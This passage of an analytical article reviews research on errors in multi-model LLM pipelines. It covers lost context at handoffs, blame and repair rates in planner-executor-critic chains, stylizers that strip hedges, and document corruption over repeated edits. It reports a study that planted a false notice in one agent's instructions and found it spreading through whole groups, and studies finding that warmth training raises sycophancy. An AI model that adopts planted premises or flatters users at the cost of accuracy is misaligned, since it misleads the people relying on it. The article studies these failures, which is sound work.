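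*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of that difference on mathematics problems. Each chain ran in two versions with the same model, stages and instructions. In the first version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the second, it also received the original problem. With gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, a four-stage chain solved 15.0 percent of one set of problems in the first version and 55.5 percent in the second. That was the largest gap, but 17 of 20 models did clearly worse in the first version on the same problems. Newer models did too, with a gap of 37.0 points for gemma-4-12B.

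When Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all the words of the problem with blanks, the later stages gained nothing, so the extra length of the input wasn't what helped. Most of the damage came from handoffs that condensed the problem, for instance when a stage listed the numerical quantities but not how they were related. In one three-stage chain, telling that stage to also keep the relationships cut gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0.

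Showing the problem again worked best just after the handoff that had lost information. In a chain where the second handoff did the condensing, showing the problem right after it recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points that gemma-3-12B could regain, while showing it one stage earlier made the result slightly worse. For the leaflet, this suggests giving the trial report to whichever stage follows the planner's summary, although solving equations is very different from reporting a finding faithfully. Even with the problem shown again, the better of the two chains did much worse than a single call to gemma-3-12B, which solved 79.5 percent of the problems.

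Repeatedly rewriting ordinary text without the original has a similar effect. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes chains in which models translate or rephrase a passage, each working from the previous version. Small changes in wording and detail accumulated, and adding more languages or models often made the distortion worse, so mixing models does not by itself protect against it.

Still, seeing the original prompt can't be the whole explanation. It would have helped Singh and Pawar's reviewer little, because a question about Boeing's costs doesn't contain the costs. The prompt in the three-model experiment contained no evidence about black holes or the Roman Empire, but the models had learned about these subjects in training, so one could recognise another's mistake. The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the three-model experiment used the models' own mistakes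 on familiar subjects, while Singh and Pawar used plausible false numbers that the later stages had no way to refute.

### Errors in larger groups

Research on larger groups of models has produced some alarming figures for error growth, which depend heavily on what the researchers counted. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and group structure on work such as financial analysis, web research and programming. They report that "independent" groups, whose members work separately, amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups under a coordinating model.

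These factors have little in common with the amplification factor of the three-model experiment. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the logs of each run to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the ratio of wrong answers. They also define a separate ratio, the group's failure rate divided by a single model's, and report that it is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates, 37.0 percent for independent groups and 46.6 percent for single models, give about 1.18. For coordinated groups, which succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, the ratio is almost exactly 1. The factor of 17.2 also cannot describe an error that grows as it passes from model to model, because the members of an independent group never read each other's work.

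When a coordinator or other members of the group examined the outputs, factual errors fell by 22.7 percent on average compared with a single model, but they rose by 4.6 percent when a program only joined the outputs together. However, the log-based factor didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the groups' other features.

Some errors spread through a whole group of models. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false notice, about the move of a data source, in the instructions of the first model in a group. They counted a model as adopting the notice if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the output mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, every model eventually adopted the notice, even in groups that included a reviewer or a quality tester. In the two frameworks that ran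 as chains, the notice spread one stage at a time.

This was a severe test because models normally treat their instructions as authoritative, and nothing in the task gave them a reason to doubt a plausible notice. It shows how far an unchallenged premise can spread, but does not measure how often an ordinary drafting error would. The spread also depended heavily on where the notice started. In two frameworks where a supervising model directed several workers, a false notice planted with the supervisor reached the whole group. A notice planted with a worker reached 15.9 percent in one framework and 9.7 percent in the other, because it had to get past the supervisor first.

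In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate a question after one, two or all three had been given a false passage about it. For a fairer comparison, they measured each debate against a majority vote among three copies that had the same exposure but did not discuss the question. They tested three open models on questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality.

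With one misinformed member, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points less accurate. The two members who hadn't read the passage could outvote the third, but in discussion they sometimes adopted the third's answer. Debate helped only when at least two of the three were misinformed, and it then raised accuracy by up to 24 points when the members voted at the end. So a group may resist a single error because the uninformed members outnumber the misinformed one, not because of anything they say to each other. A chain has no such majority, since each stage usually has one predecessor and no vote.

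Response order mattered here too. When the misinformed member responded last in each round, members that disagreed with it adopted its answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 17 percent when it responded first. Becker and colleagues also tested two remedies. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three members had read the false passage, and did no measurable harm when the passage was true. An additional model that listed unsupported claims before the vote, but after the others had given their solutions, changed 2 to 25 percent of final answers and never improved accuracy.

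## Repair, harm and blame in a planner, executor and critic chain

A later stage in a chain can correct an earlier error or spoil a right answer. Amine Barrak counted both in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, published in October 2025. The study used multiple-choice questions, so every stage's answer is either right or wrong. The planner proposes an answer, unlike the hospital's planner, which chooses content for others to write out. The executor reads the question and the planner's answer, then gives its own. The critic reads the question and both earlier answers, then gives the final one.

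Barrak filled the roles with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tested eight of the 27 possible assignments. The questions came from AGIEval (263 from standardised exams), PythonIO (127 on programming) and LogiQA (283 on logic). Barrak calls the Claude model 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 4 in another. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the scores are out of date, but repair and blame can be calculated the same way for newer models.

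### The blame rule and its eight cases

Barrak's rule compares each stage's answer with the correct one. If the final answer is right, the rule charges nobody. If it is wrong, the rule applies these tests in order:

1. If the executor was right and the critic wrong, charge the critic.
2. Otherwise, if the planner was right and the executor wrong, charge the executor.
3. Otherwise, charge the planner.

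The last column of the table uses a different rule, which also assigns blame to any stage that received a wrong answer and passed on a wrong answer.

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Barrak's rule charges | Charged if missed errors count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Nobody | Nobody |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Nobody | Nobody |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor | Executor and critic |
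| Wrong | Right | Right | Nobody | Nobody |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic | Critic |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Nobody | Nobody |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner | All three |

If no later stage repairs a planner's error, Barrak's rule always assigns the blame to the planner, even though the executor and the critic also had the question and could have answered it correctly. Barrak's conclusion that most failures start with the planner is partly a result of this rule.

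The AGIEval results show how much the choice of rule matters. The eight chains produced 2,104 final answers, of which 228 were wrong. Critics had spoiled a right answer in 19 of those cases. Executors had spoiled 11 right answers, some of which a critic may have corrected. If blame goes to the stage where the answer went wrong, the planner is therefore responsible for 198 to 209 failures, or 87 to 92 percent. Under the other rule, the critic shares the blame for all 228, because its answer is the final answer. Neither figure shows which stage is the main cause of failure. Two other results are more informative. Later stages rarely spoiled a right answer, and more than half of the planners' 377 wrong answers stayed wrong at every stage.

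The rule can also name the wrong stage, because it doesn't compare the stages' answers with each other. Suppose the correct answer is A and the planner, executor and critic answer B, C and D. The rule assigns the error to the planner, although the critic produced the final answer, D. If they answer B, A and B, the rule assigns the error to the critic, although the critic may only have returned to the planner's wrong answer. A log of the letter each stage chose would settle both cases.

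Models probably often replace one wrong answer with another. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that debated answers or revised their own, and found that 53 to 94 percent of revisions ended in a wrong answer. They report that fewer than 2 percent of revisions started from a right answer, but that can't be true of all their results. GPT-4.1 made 126 revisions on a set of graduate-level science questions and lost two points of accuracy, so at least a dozen of those revisions must have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

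### Does the planner matter most?

As planner, GPT-4o was wrong on 40.5 percent of AGIEval questions, Claude on 13.4 percent and Gemini on 7.4 percent. In the same order, their error rates were 11.0, 3.9 and 0.8 percent on PythonIO, and 28.6, 22.0 and 15.2 percent on LogiQA. Gemini was clearly the best model to answer first, but that doesn't show that the planner's role matters more than the others. Testing that requires changing the model in one role while keeping the others fixed.

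A few of Barrak's chains differ at only one stage, which allows a comparison of the planner and the executor. With Gemini as executor and critic, replacing Claude with Gemini as planner led to eight more correct answers on 263 AGIEval questions. With Claude as planner and critic, replacing GPT-4o with Claude as executor also led to eight more. The comparison is rough because the two upgrades aren't equal in size, but it doesn't suggest that the planner matters more than the executor.

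Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, made such replacements systematically, with planners that really do plan and executors that carry out the plan using tools. They ran a weak and a strong model in all four combinations. Let a with two subscripts be the accuracy with a weak (W) or strong (S) planner, followed by a weak or strong executor. The average gain from a better planner is

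φ(planner) = ½(a_SW − a_WW) + ½(a_SS − a_WS),

and the gain from a better executor has the same form with the roles exchanged. On FinanceBench, the test behind the Boeing example, two small models scored 28.7 percent. A larger planner lowered this to 20.0, a larger executor raised it to 60.0, and upgrading both gave 57.3. The better planner was therefore worth −5.7 points and the better executor 34.3. On a test that involves looking up clinical records, the order was reversed, with 29.0 points for the planner and 3.0 for the executor. Which role deserves the best model depends on the task.

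### What the repair and harm rates are rates of

Barrak defines repair as turning the previous stage's wrong answer into a right one, and harm as the reverse. The published rates look small.

| Stage | Published repair rate | Published harm rate | Repairs | Harms | Answers handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini as executor | 1.27% | 0.25% | 10 | 2 | 789 |
| Claude as executor | 10.01% | 0.25% | 79 | 2 | 789 |
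| GPT-4o as executor | 2.28% | 1.33% | 12 | 7 | 526 |
| Gemini as critic | 2.66% | 0.25% | 21 | 2 | 789 |
| Claude as critic | 3.04% | 1.90% | 16 | 10 | 526 |
| GPT-4o as critic | 5.20% | 0.89% | 41 | 7 | 789 |

The paper describes its percentages as aggregated across all experiments and doesn't give the counts behind them. But all twelve percentages match whole numbers of answers only if they cover AGIEval alone and count every answer a stage handled, right or wrong. The totals confirm this, since planners gave 1,727 right answers on AGIEval, and adding 179 repairs and subtracting 30 harms gives 1,876, exactly the number of right final answers.

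The useful repair rate divides repairs by the wrong answers a stage received, and the useful harm rate divides harms by the right ones. Executors repaired 101 of 377 wrong answers (26.8 percent) and made 11 of 1,727 right answers wrong (0.6 percent). Critics repaired 78 of 287 (27.2 percent) and made 19 of 1,817 wrong (1.0 percent). Claude's 10.01 percent isn't calculated this way, so it doesn't mean that Claude repaired a tenth of the errors it received.

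The change also moves Gemini ahead of GPT-4o in the ranking, though Claude stays first. Barrak calls Gemini a weak corrector, but as executor it never followed GPT-4o, the planner that made the most errors, so it had fewer errors to correct. If each planner's errors were spread evenly over its chains, Claude repaired about 49 percent of the wrong answers it received as executor, Gemini 14 percent and GPT-4o 8 percent. These figures still overstate Claude's skill at repair, because questions that only GPT-4o gets wrong are easier to correct than those Gemini gets wrong.

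On the same assumption, GPT-4o made most of its 41 repairs as critic in the chain where it was also the planner and executor. Barrak's praise for it as a "high-reward" critic therefore rests mainly on a chain in which it had many errors to find.

### When one more reviewer lowers accuracy

With the right denominators, the two rates predict what a further stage will do. Let a be the share of answers that are right when they reach a reviewer, r the share of wrong answers it repairs, and h the share of right answers it spoils. Afterwards, the right answers are those it left alone plus those it repaired:

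next a = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Suppose a reviewer repairs a fraction r of wrong answers and harms a fraction h of correct ones. Accuracy a stops changing when repairs equal harms, so that (1 − a)r = ah, which gives a limit of a = r/(r + h). The reviewer raises accuracy if a is below this limit and lowers it if a is above.

A reviewer that repairs 10 percent of wrong answers (r = 0.10) and spoils 2 percent of right ones (h = 0.02) has a limit of 83.3 percent. If the drafter is right 60 percent of the time, review raises accuracy to 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 62.8 percent. If the drafter is right 95 percent of the time, review lowers accuracy to 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 93.6 percent. Accuracy falls in the second case, even though the reviewer is five times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it receives nineteen right answers for every wrong one.

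With Barrak's published rates, this formula underestimates the rise on AGIEval. Pooled over the executors, the rates are 4.8 and 0.5 percent, which predict a rise from 82.1 to 82.5 percent. The actual rise was to 86.4 percent, as the corrected rates predict.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recursion for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict the results of five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results on the eight models they tested, and models that started at different accuracies ended at about the same accuracy. The formula assumes that r and h stay constant, which is less plausible in a chain where each stage is a different model. It also averages over questions, but if no model in the chain can answer a question,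 r is zero for that question however many stages attempt it.

The limit also depends heavily on h, which is hard to measure when it is small. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 contest mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Different reviewers then read the same solutions, and the solver revised once whenever a reviewer objected. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as reviewer, the solver repaired 12 answers and spoiled none, using a little over five times the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Tanveer reports a repair rate of 43 percent, which is the share of the reviewer's objections that led to repairs. The rate to use in the recursion is the share of wrong answers repaired, which is 25 percent.

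With r = 0.25 and h = 0, the limit would be 100 percent. But a reviewer that spoils nearly 6 percent of right answers could still review 52 of them without spoiling any, and its limit would be only about 82 percent. Tanveer's result is therefore good evidence for adding this reviewer to a solver that is right half the time, but almost no evidence for adding it to one that is right 95 percent of the time.

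A poor reviewer can also have a low harm rate if the solver ignores its mistaken objections. When Flash-Lite reviewed its own solutions, it objected to 18 of the 52 right ones. The solver ignored 15 of these objections and acted on three, which made all three answers wrong. Barrak's chain lacks this protection because the critic writes the final answer itself. But a solver can also ignore valid objections. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) defines the "neglect rate" as the share of correctly flagged wrong answers that the solver submits again unchanged. By Tanveer's counts, that was 9 of 41 for the self-review and 3 of 27 for gpt-oss-20b.

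Extra reviewers can improve accuracy even when most revisions end in a wrong answer, contrary to what Nilayam and colleagues predict. In the recursion, replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged, so only repairs and harms affect it. Half of the answers that changed after gpt-oss-20b's objections were still wrong, yet accuracy rose by 12 points.

A result from Jiang and colleagues seems to fit the recursion. They added a verifier that checks the plan before the executor acts on it. With GLM-5.1 as verifier, accuracy rose from 69.9 to 74.5 percent when GLM-5.1 had also written the plan, but fell from 80.4 to 75.3 percent when the stronger GPT-5.4 had written it. Two results can't test a formula with two unknown rates, but we would expect this pattern from a reviewer whose limit is about 75 percent. When GPT-5.4 verified GLM-5.1's plans, accuracy rose from 69.9 to 83.8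 percent.

### A gain that came before any handoff

Barrak's main claim is that accountability improves accuracy. Barrak compares a simple chain, which passes on the question and a one-letter answer, with an "accountable" one, which passes on each stage's output in a fixed, validated format and records which stages repaired or harmed the answer. The record can't have helped, because a program computes it from the correct answers, which the models never see. Any benefit must come from the format or the instructions that go with it.

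| Planner, executor, critic | AGIEval, simple → structured | PythonIO, simple → structured | LogiQA, simple → structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 91.6 → 93.5 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 81.3 → 85.2 |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 91.3 → 90.5 | 99.2 → 98.4 | 82.8 → 83.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 81.4 → 90.9 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 79.6 → 80.6 |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 89.0 → 89.7 | 61.4 → 97.6 | 79.6 → 79.5 |
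| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 89.0 → 86.7 | 63.8 → 96.9 | 78.5 → 79.9 |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 91.3 → 92.4 | 71.7 → 98.4 | 78.5 → 85.5 |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 87.1 → 92.4 | 71.7 → 99.2 | 81.3 → 83.8 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 57.4 → 77.2 | 73.2 → 89.0 | 71.5 → 71.4 |

(For Gemini, Gemini and GPT-4o on LogiQA, the paper's table has 82.28 percent, which no whole number of right answers out of 283 can produce. The 85.5 comes from its text.)

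The largest gains are on PythonIO, and most of them can't be due to handoffs. GPT-4o scored 69.3 percent when it answered alone and 89.0 percent as planner, before any handoff. The full chain of three GPT-4o stages also scored 89.0 percent. Claude went from 53.5 percent alone to 96.1 percent as planner, and the two later stages added only 1.5 points. Gemini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 99.2 percent in all three conditions.

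The most likely explanation for GPT-4o's result is that the planner's instructions gave it room to reason. Working alone, it took 0.7 seconds and cost $0.0009 per question. At the study's prices, that buys fewer than 50 output tokens even if the input were free, so GPT-4o can have written little more than an answer letter. Claude had a larger budget when working alone, so its low score may have more to do with the required answer format.

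Other tests of predicting program output show gains of this size from reasoning alone. On CRUXEval, a 2024 set of 800 Python functions, GPT-4 scored 63 percent when it answered directly and 81.9 percent when it reasoned step by step. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports 88.7 percent for GPT-4o on the same test with step-by-step reasoning, close to its 89.0 percent as Barrak's planner. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), three newer models each scored 33 to 55 points higher with reasoning on than with it off or at its minimum.

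Handoffs did make a difference elsewhere. On AGIEval, GPT-4o rose from 43.7 percent alone to 59.5 percent as planner and 77.2 percent by the end of the all-GPT-4o chain, so more than half of the gain came from the later stages. The structured format also seems to have stopped weaker critics from discarding good answers. In the simple chains on PythonIO, accuracy depended almost entirely on the last model. It was 99 percent when Gemini came last, 72 to 73 percent when GPT-4o did, and 61 to 64 percent when Claude did. When GPT-4o followed two Gemini stages, it must have replaced many right answers with wrong ones. In the structured version of that chain, accuracy was 98.4 percent, well above the 89.0 percent that GPT-4o reached as planner, so GPT-4o must often have kept Gemini's answer. Leaving GPT-4o out would have had the same benefit.

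### Mixed chains and the best single model

Barrak recommends giving each model the role that suits it, with Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. This chain correctly answered 606 of the 673 questions in the three tests, compared with 608 for Gemini alone.

| System | Right answers out of 673 |
|---|---|
| Gemini in all three roles | 613 |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 610 |
| Gemini alone | 608 |
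| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o (recommended) | 606 |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 599 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 593 |

The best mixed chain was two questions ahead of Gemini alone, which is no evidence of an advantage. This is unsurprising given the recursion, because Gemini's answers were already right about 90 percent of the time and the reviewers were weaker models. Mixed teams did better on Jiang and colleagues' tool-using tasks. The best three-model team reached 83.8 percent at $0.039 per task, while teams with one model in all three roles reached 69 to 72 percent at $0.029 to $0.126. But Jiang and colleagues did not compare these teams with a single model working without a planner or verifier.

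Barrak estimates that the structured chains cost two to three times as much as single models and took 20 to 25 seconds instead of about two. But Gemini alone, the model a builder would actually choose, took 11 to 15 seconds, so the chains took closer to twice as long as it did. The recommended chain calls Gemini first and then two more models, yet it got two fewer answers right on these tests than Gemini alone.

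## When the stylizer changes how strong a claim is

Barrak could count repairs and harms because every stage gave an answer that was either right or wrong. Such a count would miss some of the harm a stylizer can do, because a sentence can keep every name and number and still be false. Suppose the hospital's drafter correctly copies the finding that the drug "may cut readmissions by roughly 12 percent in adults under 65", and the stylizer changes it to "cuts readmissions by exactly 12 percent". A program that compares the numbers with the trial report would find no error.

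*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) describes how to detect this without knowing the truth about the drug by looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. The trial report allows that the drug has no effect, that the true reduction is 11 percent, or that the drug works only in younger patients. The rewritten sentence rules out all three. Changing "often" to "always" likewise rules out the exceptions that "often" allows. The source doesn't support the stronger claim, even if that claim happens to be true. Nnamdi and colleagues (2026), whom Kaliutau cites on clinical, legal and scientific text, call such shifts "epistemic erosion".

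### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text they are supposed to reword. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, the change from a source s to its rewrite t is

δ = c(t) − c(s).

A model's certainty distortion is the share of its rewrites in which δ is not zero. Because c can't be measured directly from a text, a judge model (GPT-5.4-mini) compared both texts without labels and rated which sounded more certain on a five-point scale. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

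When five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers, they changed the certainty of 38 to 64 percent of them. When they rewrote the sentences as newspaper reports, the range was 44 to 75 percent. The rates were lower for sentences from radiology reports, at 24 to 38 percent for paraphrases and 13 to 27 percent for plain-language versions for patients. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

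Larger models also had this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7 percent of the sentences it rewrote as news, Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 69.5 percent, and GPT-5.4 changed 46.1 percent. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15.1 percent of all its sentences, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. A builder can't assume every stylizer errs in the same direction.

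These rates include slight differences, which people often disagree about. Agreement among the human annotators who judged 240 of the pairs was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge model tracked their average opinion better than a typical annotator did, so it is a reasonable instrument, but "distorted" here often means a change much milder than a dropped "may". The rates were also lower in whole documents. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims in academic abstracts and 2 to 5 percent of the sentences in radiology reports, although Belem and colleagues had not validated that version of the measure against human judgments.

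Several rewriting stages could make the problem worse. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. Nearly all the change in scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, but the change in radiology sentences kept growing, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20 to 40 percent.

A second experiment is closer to the hospital's leaflet, and its results are more alarming. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models rewrite 1,200 clinical documents for patients. The documents contained 9,184 marked phrases, each pairing a condition with wording that shows how certain it is, such as "possible pneumonia". The models left out more than half of the conditions. Of those they kept, they preserved the level of certainty for 34 to 39 percent and turned 43 to 45 percent into definite statements.

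The 43 to 45 percent figure may well overstate how often the models dropped hedges. More than a third of the marked phrases are firm denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which contain no hedge. If a model reworded a denial in a way the scoring didn't recognise, the result would look like a definite diagnosis. The published categories also don't account for 13 to 16 percent of the retained conditions in these patient versions. Still, the models added doubt in only about 1 to 2 percent of cases, so their errors clearly tend toward too much certainty.

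Telling the models to preserve uncertainty helped only partly. In Du and colleagues' patient versions, the models preserved certainty correctly 7 to 10 percentage points more often, but at most 48 percent of the time. In Belem and colleagues' news rewrites, three added instructions lowered the share of distorted sentences from 64.3 to 41.9 percent. The instruction about certainty mostly changed the direction of the errors. The models now weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, so the text was no longer overconfident on average, even though many sentences were still distorted.

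Models seem to recognise a hedge more easily than they keep one when rewriting. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level out of five 78.4 percent of the time. This suggests using a separate model to compare the stylizer's text with the draft, though that model is easier to mislead when the stylizer has reworded the whole passage.

### The same altered sentence in new prose

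Kaliutau tested that kind of comparison with 80 short English passages, each with one planted change. The change altered a word like "may" in 40 passages, altered a frequency or quantity like "often" or "some" in 29, and made an approximate figure exact in 11. Four judge models then decided, under three conditions, whether the altered passage preserved the original's meaning.

In the first condition, the planted change was the only difference. In the second, a model had reworded all the surrounding sentences but kept the altered sentence word for word. The third used the same reworded passages, but the judge also had a short checklist with instructions to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and to reject any change in certainty even if the gist was the same. The right verdict was always to reject, and the table shows the number of mistakes.

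| Judge | Wrongly approved, planted change only | Wrongly approved, surrounding prose rewritten | Wrongly approved, same rewrites with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewriting the text around the planted change raised wrong approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. No judge approved a passage with only the planted change and then rejected its rewritten version. The checklist lowered wrong approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points. Of the 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing, but no values for them would have reversed any of these effects.

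The most likely reason is that a one-word difference stands out when everything else matches. After a full rewrite, almost every word differs, and the judge has to work out which differences matter. A stylizer always creates this harder case. GLM caught every planted change when the test swapped single words, so a builder who ran only that test would have expected it to miss nothing.

One passage shows that a judge can notice a change and still let it through. The original began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted change replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the change when it appeared alone but approved it in the rewritten passage, saying the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" left the overall meaning intact. With the checklist, it rejected the same text and cited the change of frequency. Without the checklist, DeepSeek had applied a looser standard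 than the experiment intended.

Such cases were probably a minority. Judges wrongly approved rewritten passages 166 times, and only 26 of their explanations contained both the original qualifier and its replacement. Gemma made 61 of these wrong approvals and never mentioned both. These omissions suggest that judges often overlooked the change, though they don't prove it.

In a review of 24 of Kaliutau's rewritten passages, 20 seemed to contain at least one other shift in meaning besides the planted one. These extra shifts gave the judges more reasons to reject, which makes the rise in approvals more striking. But they also mean that a judge with the checklist could have rejected a passage for something other than the planted change. The experiment had no faithful full rewrites, so we can't tell from it how many good texts the checklist would block. The only acceptable texts in the test differed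 from the original by a heading, and GLM with the checklist still rejected 8 of 77.

Gemma wrote all the rewrites and was also one of the judges, and a single reviewer selected the planted changes. In 2 of the 24 reviewed passages, the rewrite had made the planted change ambiguous, for instance by stating an exception to "always" in the next sentence. The size of the effect will surely differ with other stylizers, but the effect was consistent across four judges, which makes its direction credible.

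A stylizer can also affect a check that compares a claim directly with the evidence. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven open models judged a scientific claim to be supported by a table or figure, before and after another model rewrote the claim. Accuracy mostly held steady, but when the rewrite was more cautious in tone, every model became more likely to answer "supported", even for claims that the evidence refuted. For those false claims, the probability of that answer rose by 2 to 9 percentage points. Inserting a single cautious word such as "approximately" raised it by 1 to 4 points.

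Some of that is reasonable, because a weaker claim needs less support. But telling the stylizer to hedge everything is a poor remedy for overstatement, because it would make the leaflet vaguer and give the drafter's wrong figure of 21 percent a slightly better chance of passing a check.

### Large losses over repeated edits

Lost hedges are small and frequent errors. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found a very different pattern when models repeatedly edited whole documents. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and program code. Each task pairs an instruction with its inverse, so a model that makes no mistakes restores the original document. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back.

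The score after k edits, which make up k/2 of these round trips, is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ),

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document that comes back, and sim is a program that compares their content on a scale from 0 to 1. There is a separate program for each kind of document. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not.

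| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These were the best of 19 models, and on average they lost a quarter of the content over 20 edits. The average loss over all 19 was about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost a smaller share, on average, in later round trips than in the first. At the first trip's rate, only 55 percent of the content would have remained after ten, but 73.1 percent did. This may be because the tasks repeated during a run, so the parts of a document that a given task tends to damage had already been damaged.

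Most of the loss came from a few severe errors. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points, and these failures account for at least 80 percent of every model's total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 19 percent on average, but 62 percent of its runs had no critical failure. The average therefore describes few of its documents well, and someone who checked only a handful could easily conclude that the model was safe.

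Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, and the strongest mostly by changing it. A wrong entry is harder to notice than a missing one, especially for a later stage that never saw the original. Basic tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 percent with them and 71.5 percent without.

A hospital leaflet passes through three stages rather than twenty edits, and changing its tone is a much simpler task than splitting and merging a ledger. The scores after two edits are therefore more relevant to it than the headline loss of a quarter. That loss is probably also out of date for the best current models, since the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 percent for GPT-4o to 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4, sixteen months later. The finding that errors are rare but large may hold for longer, because stronger models had critical failures in fewer runs,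 but those failures still caused most of their losses.

### Does a warm tone cost accuracy?

Because the hospital wants its leaflet to sound warm, a builder might choose a stylizer trained for warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five models on the results. On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the original models. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points. The paper's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tests range from 4.9 to 8.6.

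Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, to test whether any further training would have had the same effect. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. This is good evidence that the style mattered, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that explanation. They trained warm versions of three models on a larger set of similar conversations, and also trained a neutral version of each on the original replies. The neutral training also lowered many scores, often by as much as the warm training. The researchers attribute these declines to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests. On one test of factual recall, the warm versions of two models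 lost four points more than the neutral versions, but the third model's warm version lost nine points less.

Both results can be right. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations as the earlier experiment, which may be why neutral training did damage in theirs. Their results make warmth a less certain cause of the losses, but they don't explain why cold training on the same conversations did so little harm in the earlier experiment.

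Most builders will ask for warmth in the instructions, and this can also affect accuracy. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere, its factual recall score fell from 73.2 to 62.0 percent. Instructing it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best score of all the prompts they tried. But the effects varied by model. The warm-everywhere instruction raised a small Llama model's mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 percent and halved its medical reasoning score.

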